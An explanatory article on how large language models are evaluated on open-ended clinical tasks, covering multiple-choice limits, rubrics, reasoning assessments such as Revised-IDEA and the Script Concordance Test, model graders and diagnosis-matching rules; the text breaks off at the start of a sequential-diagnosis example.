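# How language models are graded on open-ended diagnosis and treatment planning

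## What is an open-ended clinical task, and why is a multiple-choice score not enough?

Large language models (LLMs) are the artificial intelligence systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given a description of a patient, an LLM can list possible diagnoses, suggest a blood test or draft a treatment plan, and many doctors and patients already use LLMs for these tasks. To measure how well LLMs do them, researchers first used questions from the multiple-choice exams that doctors take to get licensed. The most popular collection, MedQA, takes its English questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

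Models now score close to the maximum on multiple-choice medical exams, which leaves little room to measure improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 95.84% of MedQA questions correctly in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), and in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* four models from four companies scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese national exam. Doctors don't get a list of possible answers with each patient, so researchers increasingly set open-ended tasks, in which a model must write its own answer in free text. These tasks are closer to medical work but much harder to grade, because an answer key alone cannot determine whether three paragraphs of advice are right.

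### One patient, two tests

Tests of LLMs usually describe the patient in a *vignette*, a short written case. Here is an invented one in exam form:

> A 61-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain in her chest that worsens when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement 12 days ago. Her heart rate is 115 beats a minute, her blood oxygen is 90%, and her left calf is swollen and tender. Her chest X-ray is normal. What is the most likely diagnosis?
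>
> A. Pneumonia
> B. Pulmonary embolism
> C. Heart attack
> D. Collapsed lung

The answer is B, a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung.

In an open-ended version, the same woman's case might consist of one line about chest pain and several pages of records, which mention a thyroid prescription and an old wrist fracture as well as the knee. The model might have to choose tests, most importantly a CT scan of the lung arteries. It might have to diagnose her, usually by giving a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, with the most likely first. Or it might have to plan treatment, which means choosing a drug to stop the clot growing, first checking that she can take it safely so soon after surgery, and saying how long she should stay on it.

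*Management reasoning* covers decisions about tests, treatment, monitoring and follow-up. Medical educators increasingly treat it as separate from diagnostic reasoning, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It often allows more than one defensible plan. For example, one good doctor might start treating the woman's embolism with injections and another with tablets.

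### What the options give away

Most obviously, the four options give the test-taker the candidate answers. Someone who would never have thought of an embolism can recognise it in the list or reach it by ruling out the other three. A shorter list helps more. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the right answer alongside one wrong one, then added more wrong options, and accuracy fell with each addition.

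The last line of the vignette also specifies what the test-taker must decide. Asking for the "most likely diagnosis" implies that the vignette contains enough facts to make one. A doctor seeing this woman in person must decide whether to name a diagnosis yet, order a scan first, or start treatment before the scan results arrive.

According to the systematic review *Large language models for generating medical examinations*, a good exam question has an opening passage with all the information needed to answer it, one clearly best answer, and wrong options ("distractors") that look plausible to people who don't know the subject in detail. The question writer has therefore already chosen the relevant facts, including the knee operation and the calf but leaving out the wrist fracture.

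The wording of the options can itself give away the answer. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only the four options, without the question, and picked the right one 35.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in medical ethics, at 46.8%, where phrases like "informed consent" tend to mark the right answer. In *ReMedQA* (2026), Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, reached 44.1% on MedQA, also without the questions. They attribute such results to patterns in the options and possibly to some leakage of exam questions into the training data.

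### What replaces the answer key

When a question has no answer options, a grader can compare the response with a *reference answer* or a *rubric*. A reference answer is the diagnosis, plan or chain of reasoning that experts or a published case report supply as correct. A rubric is a written set of criteria, often weighted, such as "recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries" or "checks the risk of bleeding before starting treatment". Physicians can apply either, but their time is expensive, so large studies often use a *model grader* (or "LLM judge"), an LLM that scores another model's response. Researchers then have to check the model grader's scores against physicians' scores, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

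An answer that is a list needs two scores. Suppose the reference answer for the woman has four tests: a heart tracing, a chest X-ray, a kidney blood test and the CT scan. A model proposes six tests, and three are on the reference list. *Precision* is the share of the model's proposals that are on the reference list, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of the reference list that the model proposed, here 3 out of 4, or 75%.

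A model can easily score high on recall or precision alone. If it orders 40 tests, including the right four, it has 100% recall but only 10% precision, and the patient undergoes 36 unnecessary tests. If it orders only the CT scan, it has perfect precision but 25% recall. A multiple-choice question can't measure this trade-off because the test-taker can pick only one answer.

### How far exam scores overstate ability

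The widest comparison is *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 39 medical benchmarks, or standard test sets. The reviewers classed 21 as tests of knowledge (mostly exam questions), 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. The reviewers conclude that exam results are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

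The direction of that gap is believable, but its size means little because the practice figures measure different things. They include the share of diagnoses a model got right (45.82% on a benchmark called DiagnosisArena), the share of tasks it completed in a simulated hospital record system (69.67% on MedAgentBench) and a rubric score for health conversations (about 60% on HealthBench). The best scores also came from different models. Gong and colleagues say that the metrics are not directly comparable and rate their certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low. The DiagnosisArena cases were hard even for practising physicians, who averaged only 20%, so a model's score of 46% does not show that it fails at routine diagnosis.

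A fairer test asks the same questions with and without the answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with twelve models and 2,576 exam questions. Mean accuracy dropped from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. Models with extra medical training seemed to depend on the options more than general models did, although this pattern did not hold on every question set.

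Cocchieri and colleagues ran much the same comparison and got a much smaller effect. GPT-5-mini went from 94.4% on MedQA with options to 90.1% without them. Some small models improved. Llama-3-8B, an older open model from Meta, rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, but the size of the effect probably also depends on how the answers are graded. Cocchieri and colleagues had a model grader match each free-text answer to one of the original four options where it could. This grader may match a vague answer to the correct option when the only alternatives are three clearly different diseases.

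In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found that multiple choice helped some models and hurt others at triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

### Taking away the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the multiple-choice format but replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the invented case, this would replace "Pulmonary embolism". A model that had reasoned its way to embolism should then choose "None of the other answers", while a model that picks the most familiar match might choose pneumonia. A clinician checked each altered question, and the study kept the 68 in which "None of the other answers" was correct. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by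 step.

| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

(These figures follow the article's table; its text assigns three of the drops to different models.) DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest drops, are "reasoning models", meaning their developers trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

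These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted at the time that stronger ones, such as GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were missing. Other groups have since run the same test on newer models. On 1,259 MedQA questions, Cocchieri and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94.4% to 72.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 91.4% to 58.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both set to low reasoning effort. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a still newer model though no longer OpenAI's latest, on difficult published cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Without written reasoning, it chose "None of the Above" only about half the time when that was the right answer. When that option was replaced with "I don't know", the model chose it in about a quarter of cases.

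The weakness persisted beyond the first set of models, but it is less clear which ability is weak. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should not lose marks, and a drop suggests pattern matching. GPT-5-mini's results don't fit this explanation well. The model answered 90.1% of MedQA correctly in free text with no options, but only 72.4% when given three wrong options and a "none" option. It could apparently answer many of those questions correctly unaided, but abandoned the right answer when shown other options. That is worrying in a medical adviser, but it is different from being unable to diagnose.

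The test itself also has problems. Bedi and colleagues tested no human participants, so nobody knows how much doctors' scores would drop on the same altered questions. The clinician also rejected about a third of their altered questions. The later studies applied the change by rule to far larger sets, and if a similar share of their questions still had a defensible answer among the remaining options, some responses were wrongly counted as errors.

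### From exam questions to real patients

None of these experiments involves a real patient. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. If MedQA measures usable medical knowledge, a model that gets a question right should also do well on real patients whose care depends on the same knowledge.

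To check this, they took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten doctors' notes in which that drug or diagnosis appeared under "Assessment and Plan". They then calculated how often a model was right on the real cases given that it had been right on the matching exam question. They call this number α:

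α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question)

If exam success carried over perfectly to the real cases from hospital notes, α would be 1. GPT-4's α was 0.29, and it got 28% of the real cases right overall, so knowing that it had passed the exam question improved the forecast by only one percentage point. Llama 3's α was 0.56, against 48% overall, so passing the exam question gave some information about its performance on real cases, but not much. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on the exam, 71% to 54%, but Llama 3 did better on the real cases, 48% to 28%.

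There is some reason to doubt the flip. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% reflects missing answers as well as wrong ones. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that two cases with the same correct answer may not be clinically alike; an embolism in a textbook case may have little in common with one in a cancer patient's notes. They present the work as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now old. Still, α was well below 1 for all seven models, and they found plausible reasons. The hospital notes contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and MedQA emphasised diagnosis over treatment.

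### The answer and the reasoning

Longer, messier cases and free-text answers would fix some of this, but a correct answer can still come with bad reasons. Suppose two models both diagnose the woman's embolism. One cites the recent operation, the swollen calf and the low oxygen with a clear X-ray. The other writes that the X-ray shows the clot, when the X-ray was normal. If only the diagnosis counts, both get full marks, even though a doctor who trusted the second explanation would be relying on a finding that does not exist. A model can also interpret the evidence sensibly and still put the wrong disease first.

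Jiang and colleagues measure clinical reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer. A grader can see only *expressed reasoning*, the reasoning a response puts in writing, which may not be how the model actually reached its answer. Grading it requires a separate reference answer or rubric that covers the steps as well as the conclusion. Medical schools have built such tools for their students.

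## What happens when models take the reasoning assessments designed for doctors?

Researchers have given LLMs several assessments that medical schools use to grade reasoning, and the results seem to conflict. OpenAI's o1-preview got nearly perfect marks for its written reasoning on one assessment, far higher than senior doctors' marks, but did worse than senior trainees on another.

### What teachers look for

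Teachers usually look for four skills. One is the ability to *summarise the problem*. For the woman who is breathless 12 days after a knee replacement, a student should be able to say, for example, "acute chest pain on breathing in, with low oxygen, in a postoperative patient". This summary leaves out the thyroid prescription and replaces "sudden" and "12 days ago" with "acute" and "postoperative", broader categories that doctors associate with particular diseases. Teachers call the summary a *problem representation* and the abstract terms *semantic qualifiers*. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*, a review of how teachers assess this skill, includes 21 studies in which researchers checked whether learners used such terms.

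The student should then *rank a differential diagnosis*, with embolism above pneumonia and heart attack, and *justify the ranking* from the findings. The swollen calf supports an embolism, and the clear X-ray counts against pneumonia. Finally, the student should *revise the list* as new findings come in. If the CT scan shows no clot, embolism should move down.

Educators have not agreed on a definition of clinical reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues treat as an established finding. Some writers mean a thought process, others a performance that a teacher can observe, and others the final decision. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that screened 377 studies and concluded that clinical reasoning has many components, so people can show competence only across several different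 assessments. A single "reasoning score" therefore depends heavily on which components the assessor chose.

### Grading notes and presentations

The IDEA tool is for grading the long note that a medical student writes when a patient is admitted to hospital. Its name lists the four parts that a rater looks for:

- **I**nterpretive summary of the case
- **D**ifferential diagnosis, with a commitment to the most likely disease
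- **E**xplanation of why that disease is the most likely
- **A**lternatives, with reasons for ranking them lower

Raters using IDEA often disagreed. Researchers measured their agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from real differences between notes and near 0 if the variation comes from the raters. Jiang and colleagues report correlations of 0.53 for how well students reported the facts, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. This level of agreement is good enough for giving students feedback but not for deciding who passes.

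Revised-IDEA keeps the four parts but specifies what a note must contain to earn each score. The maximum is 10 points, with 4 for the summary and 2 for each of the other parts. The intraclass correlation rose to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). Some of the improvement may be due to the raters, since all three had helped design the tool, and they compared their scores on only 50 notes.

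The designers did not have the patients' full charts, so they graded whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected supervising doctors to check both. They also found that real notes leave a lot out. Across 252 notes by doctors in specialist training, the average score was 5.75 out of 10, and the average for alternative diagnoses was 0.49 out of 2. The designers thought these doctors had spent little time writing about alternatives, not that they lacked a separate skill. An LLM does not have this time pressure and can write out every part in full.

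Teachers use the Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) to rate learners' spoken case presentations. They rate how the learner gathered information, summarised the problem, ranked the diagnoses and chose tests, and whether they reflected on their own thinking (*metacognition*). ART's designers also wanted teachers to rate whether the learner picked the right *illness script*, a mental picture of how a disease usually appears, but dropped this item because teachers can't observe that step by listening to a presentation.

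### How the Script Concordance Test works

The Script Concordance Test (SCT) measures how people revise a judgement when they learn something new. Here is an invented item:

> A 61-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain 12 days after a knee replacement.
>
> You were thinking of pulmonary embolism.
>
> You then learn that she has taken a drug to prevent clots every day since the operation.
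>
> Pulmonary embolism is now: much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1), much more likely (+2).

The drug lowers the risk of a clot but does not remove it. A sensible doctor might think an embolism slightly less likely, or might decide that the recent surgery and the symptoms still matter more. The item has no single correct answer, so the examiners give it to a panel of experts and award marks according to how the experts voted:

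credit = votes for the chosen answer ÷ votes for the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. A test-taker who answers −1 gets full credit (6/6). An answer of 0 gets half a mark (3/6), −2 gets 1/6, and +1 and +2 get nothing. If the new fact were her old wrist fracture, nearly all the experts would choose 0, and anyone who chose +2 would lose the mark for treating an irrelevant detail as meaningful.

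Examiners can also score this kind of question against a single correct answer. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* reports on medical students who took *Clinical Data Interpretation*, a 72-item test that is scored this way. Under that scoring, a student who answered 0 to the embolism item would get no credit, even though three of ten experts chose 0. Panel scoring allows for real disagreement among doctors, but it also defines a good answer by the panel's opinion, so a model that weighed the evidence better than the experts would lose marks for it.

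Large panels are also expensive. *ER-Reason* (2025), an LLM benchmark built from emergency department records, used only three emergency physicians because the work required specialists and took so much of their time. With three votes, one doctor's change of mind can split a unanimous answer.

### High marks for written reasoning

An early study using Revised-IDEA compared GPT-4 with 39 physicians in Boston on 20 simulated cases. Each case had four stages, starting with what a nurse would know when the patient arrived and ending with test results. According to The Hospitalist, GPT-4 scored higher than both the residents (doctors in specialist training) and the attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors), but it also reasoned incorrectly more often than the doctors. This is possible because a rater can give points for a clear, complete explanation that contains a mistake.

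In a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors to reason. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. According to Agha and colleagues, the rubric covered the accuracy of the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each disease, and the next diagnostic step. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The scores don't show why access helped so little, but the doctors may have asked GPT-4 narrow questions or distrusted its answers.

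The largest comparison so far is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024). *Science* published a revised version in 2026. They ran five experiments on o1-preview, a reasoning model. Most of the scores they compared it with came from earlier studies of the same cases, including the GPT-4 study in Boston and the Goh trial.

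| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for published puzzle cases | 143 | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | On 70 of the cases, exact or very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4 |
| Explain the reasoning, graded with Revised-IDEA | 20, in four stages | Perfect score on 78 of 80 responses | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 80, GPT-4 47 of 80 |
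| Plan the patient's management | 5 | Median score 86% | Physicians 34%, physicians with GPT-4 41%, GPT-4 alone 42% |
| Diagnose and justify, using cases from the Goh trial | 6 | Median score 97% | Physicians 74%, physicians with GPT-4 76%, GPT-4 alone 92% |
| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4, but better on one heart test | 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |

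Brodeur and colleagues' results do not support their description of o1-preview's performance as superhuman in every experiment. On the six cases from the Goh trial, o1-preview led the physicians by an estimated 20.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the lead was not statistically significant. On the probability questions, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 overall. Among the results measured on a percentage scale, its clearest lead over doctors was in management, at 49 points, with a confidence interval of 31.7 to 66.3.

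The Revised-IDEA result is also less impressive than it looks. With full marks on 78 of 80 responses, o1-preview scored too close to the maximum for the tool to distinguish it from a better model. It explained its reasoning much more fully than the doctors did, but it did not clearly do better on a measure from the same experiment that matters more for safety, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses on its list when the patient first arrived. These are conditions, such as an embolism, that can kill a patient if a doctor overlooks them. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents.

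*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the physician allenlimd, argues that the rubrics favour long lists. Graders add points for each correct item and deduct none for excess, so they reward recall but not precision. A doctor who lists only the tests she would order may miss points. This seems a fair objection to a management score of 86% against 34%, because a good plan also depends on what it leaves out. Assessments of students can have the same flaw. With the Clinical Reasoning Task checklist, which *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* also used, students earned a point every time they performed one of 24 reasoning tasks, including repeats.

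allenlimd also objects that most of the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different cases and different graders. The point about cases is wrong for the Revised-IDEA, management and Goh trial comparisons, in which the doctors had worked on the same cases as the model. But scores from separate studies are still weaker evidence than scores from one study in which the same people grade everyone without knowing who wrote what.

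### The emergency department comparison

Brodeur and colleagues ran one such study, using the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's care, the later model o1 and two attending physicians each gave a differential diagnosis based on the record. Two other attending physicians graded the lists. They could rarely guess whether a list came from a person or a model, and answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

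| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Percentage of cases with the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, on the list*

The version in *Science* has similar results. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that, across 76 patients, the model scored 67.1% at triage, while the two physicians scored 50.0% and 55.3%. allenlimd points out that the difference was no longer statistically significant by the time patients were admitted. The model's advantage was largest when the least information was available.

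This is much better evidence than the simulated cases, because the records were real and unedited and the graders did not know who had written each list. But two physicians are a small sample, and the graders scored only the diagnoses, not the reasoning behind them. Diagnosis is also only part of emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go next and what to treat immediately. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist, similarly told the Science Media Centre that working from written information is a small part of what most doctors do.

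### Overreacting to new facts

Models did much worse on the Script Concordance Test. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta who also worked on the Brodeur study, and his colleagues assembled 750 questions from ten collections in several countries. Nine of the ten had never been released, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

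The study, published in 2025, covered ten models. The scores below come from *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians by PcMED Project. Each score is the share of the available credit that a model earned, so a score of 60% does not mean it got 60% of the questions right.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
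| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the ten collections but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Among the human groups, scores rose with clinical experience, which suggests that the test measures real skill.

The models' main fault was overconfidence. They chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely, as Jiang and colleagues note in their review. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. In the invented case, a model with this fault might rate an embolism as much less likely because the woman was taking a preventive drug, or change its estimate because of the old wrist fracture. A doctor who relied on the first answer might cancel the scan that would have found the clot.

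Models could be losing some marks because they use the scale differently from doctors. "Much less likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, so a model might choose −2 for a change in probability that a doctor would rate −1, and lose credit without making an error of medical judgement. This would not explain the mistakes on irrelevant facts, because a fact that changes nothing should be rated 0 however someone interprets the rest of the scale.

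It is less clear whether training models to reason makes them more overconfident. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some recent improvements in reasoning made the problem worse, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage models to commit too early. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, beat three models that were, but o3, which is also a reasoning model, came first. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop when Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", yet it was near the bottom here. Rejecting a tempting wrong answer and judging how much a small fact should count may be fairly separate abilities.

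All five models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Researchers can easily repeat the test because McCoy and colleagues made their questions available. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the public questions in a free collection of 30 medical benchmarks.

### Why o1-preview did so well and so badly

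The two results for o1-preview are compatible because the assessments reward different behaviour. Under Revised-IDEA, a response earns points for including a summary, a ranked list, an explanation and some alternatives, so thoroughness rarely lowers the score. On the SCT, the model can't improve its score by writing more, because it must choose a single number, and the best choice is often a small change or none.

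Of the five experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, the probability experiment is the closest to the SCT, because it also tested how far a new result should change a judgement. o1-preview showed little improvement over GPT-4 on it. This fits the idea that o1-preview had become very good at arguing for a diagnosis but had improved less at judging the strength of each piece of evidence. The comparison with the SCT is loose, because the probability experiment had only five cases and used scientific reference values instead of a panel's votes.

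### Does a written explanation show what the writer was thinking?

A teacher grading a student's note usually assumes that it is a sincere account of how the student thought about the patient, but this is not always true even for people. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* explains that experienced doctors combine deliberate analysis with rapid recognition of familiar patterns. A doctor might recognise the woman's embolism within seconds and only afterwards write an orderly argument from the calf, the oxygen level and the X-ray.

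One way teachers can check a doctor's reasoning is *chart-stimulated recall*, which *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (2019) describes in a guide for educators. An examiner reads the doctor's note about a real patient and then asks about the thinking behind it. A student who copied the explanation from a textbook would probably struggle to say what would have changed her mind.

The same interview is less informative with an LLM. A model can fluently answer any follow-up question, but the answer is also generated text and may reveal no more about how the model reached its diagnosis. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites experiments in which models often mispredicted how a change to their instructions would affect their answers. The problem is especially serious for metacognition. If a model writes "I may be giving too much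 weight to the recent surgery", a teacher using ART might give it credit for self-awareness, although the sentence could be a common phrase in medical writing.

A common reply is to grade only the expressed reasoning. Jiang and colleagues define this as the quality of the information use, justification and decisions that a reader can observe in a response to a particular case. Agha and colleagues plan to take the same approach in a study of six leading models, each tested with and without extended thinking. Human raters will score the written reasoning on 13 separate points, and the results are due in 2027.

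A model's explanation is worth grading because clinicians read it and act on it. If a response wrongly claims that the X-ray shows a clot, a doctor may skip the CT scan, and the effect on the patient is the same however the model came to write that sentence. A correct and specific explanation also helps the doctor check the answer, for example by examining the calf herself or noticing that the model has ignored the patient's kidney disease.

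This reply justifies grading the explanation, but not everything that teachers infer from a good grade. A teacher who has read ten excellent notes by a resident has some reason to trust him with the eleventh patient, because she expects the same habits of thought to carry over. Ten excellent explanations from a model are weaker evidence about the eleventh case, because they may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so evaluators have to test it on more cases. A high grade also does not guarantee that the explanation will help the doctor who reads it. In the Goh trial, doctors gained little from consulting a model that could outscore them.

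## How is a free-text diagnosis marked right or wrong?

A grader usually has to decide whether a diagnosis is correct before judging how well the model explains it. This can be difficult because doctors can name the same disease in different words and in more or less detail. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one doctor who writes "bacterial endocarditis" and another who writes "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". Only the second names the bacterium infecting the heart, but both doctors might treat the patient the same way.

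### Five answers under three rules

Suppose the reference answer for the woman with the knee replacement is "pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left leg", and her blood pressure is normal. A researcher could mark a model's answer by any of three rules:

- *Strict match* accepts only the wording of the reference answer.
- A *graded scale* gives more points the closer the answer comes. Nori and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 and count 4 or 5 as correct.
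- *Top-k accuracy* counts a ranked list as correct if the right diagnosis is among its first k entries. Here k is 5, and an entry is right if it would score 4 or 5 on the graded scale.

The first two rules consider only the diagnosis that the model puts first. Here are five invented answers marked by all three.

| Answer | Difference from the reference | Strict match | Graded scale | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
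| "Blood clot in the lung that travelled from the left leg" | Wording only | Wrong | 5, correct | Correct |
| "Pulmonary embolism" | Too broad: no source for the clot | Wrong | 4, correct | Correct |
| "Massive pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left leg" | Too narrow: "massive" implies dangerously low blood pressure | Wrong | 3, wrong | Wrong |
| "Pulmonary embolism from fat that escaped from the bone during surgery" | Wrong cause | Wrong | 3, wrong | Wrong |
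| "1. Pneumonia 2. Heart attack 3. Collapsed lung 4. Pulmonary embolism from a clot in the left leg" | Right diagnosis in fourth place | Wrong | 2, wrong | Correct |
| **Share correct** | | **0%** | **40%** | **60%** |

On Nori and colleagues' scale, an answer scores 4 if it names the right disease but lacks a minor detail, and the patient's care would stay largely the same. It scores 3 if it is in the right general category but has an error serious enough to change the tests or the outlook. "Massive" gets a 3 because it might lead a doctor to give a clot-dissolving drug, which could cause severe bleeding 12 days after surgery. Fat in the lungs also needs different treatment from a clot. If the pass mark were 3 instead of 4, the share of correct answers would double to 80%.

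Top-k accuracy makes sense early in a patient's care, when a doctor wants to know what to rule out. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" in fourth place may still order the CT scan. But like recall, top-k accuracy does not penalise wrong entries, and the score never falls as k rises. With k set to 3, the last answer in the table would be marked wrong.

Some studies ask for both a list and a single answer. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, models ranked three possible diagnoses from the patient's history and then chose a final one after seeing the test results. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* argues that researchers should also measure how strongly the case supports each diagnosis on the list. For example, a model that just lists common causes of chest pain could put pulmonary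 embolism fourth without noticing the patient's swollen calf.

### How a model grader decides that two diagnoses match

Strict matching takes little effort but rejects all five answers, including the one that differs only in wording. A looser automatic method counts the medical terms that an answer shares with the reference. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on 63 open-ended questions about HIV. The software allowed for synonyms and different word endings, then calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

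The scoring method still gave good answers low scores. For one patient with diarrhoea, the reference answer named the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Cryptosporidium" and listed the evidence, including the travel history and the stool test. Its answer scored 0.15, partly because it left out the species and partly because it was much longer than the reference. In another case, Gemini gave exactly the right diagnosis with an explanation and scored 0.20. Even the reference answers, when rephrased by another model, averaged only 0.53.

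A language model grader avoids much of this problem because it can compare meanings. It receives the question, the reference answer, the response and a scoring scale. Nori and colleagues' grader, called the Judge, also receives the full case report. It compares the disease, its cause, its site in the body, the level of detail and the completeness of the answer, and gives particular weight to whether any difference would change the patient's care. When physicians marked 112 of the same diagnoses, they disagreed with the Judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

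### A scale with overlapping scores

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues also used a model grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with a less precise scale. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 5 on each of five qualities: understanding of the question, reasoning, medical knowledge, freedom from demographic bias, and safety. The scale described answers in ranges that share endpoints (0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and so on) to let the grader use values in between, such as 2.5. But GPT-4o gave mostly whole numbers, and every whole number from 1 to 4 belongs to two ranges. For understanding, a 4 could mean either "mostly accurate" or "complete and precise".

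Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues reply that GPT-4o graded every model on the same scale, so the imprecision should add noise without favouring any of them. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but it is less helpful for interpreting an average score of 3.75. The scale has no pass mark, so that average can't be converted into a share of correct diagnoses.

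The scale also gives substantial credit to wrong diagnoses. One model diagnosed dementia caused by HIV in a patient who had a different brain disease, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. GPT-4o flagged that the model had missed the characteristic pattern on the brain scan, but still gave it an average score of 3 because the rest of the reasoning was coherent. That score may be fair for the response as a whole, but it is misleading as a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

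GPT-4o also made plainer mistakes, such as marking Gemini 2.5 Pro down for demographic bias because Gemini had mentioned a patient's African descent, which was medically relevant to the kidney disease in question. When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues withheld the reference answers, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.73 points on average. Without a reference, a grader has to rely on its own medical knowledge, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis can pass more easily.

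### When the model has to ask for the findings

All the tests so far give the model the findings it needs. In *sequential diagnosis*, the model starts with very little and must decide what to ask, which medical tests to order and when to stop. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a sequential diagnosis benchmark called SDBench. They used 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which doctors work through real patients' illnesses, which are usually puzzling.

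With the woman's case, the test would run like this:

1. The model reads a short opening, such as "A 61-year-old woman came to hospital with sudden chest pain."
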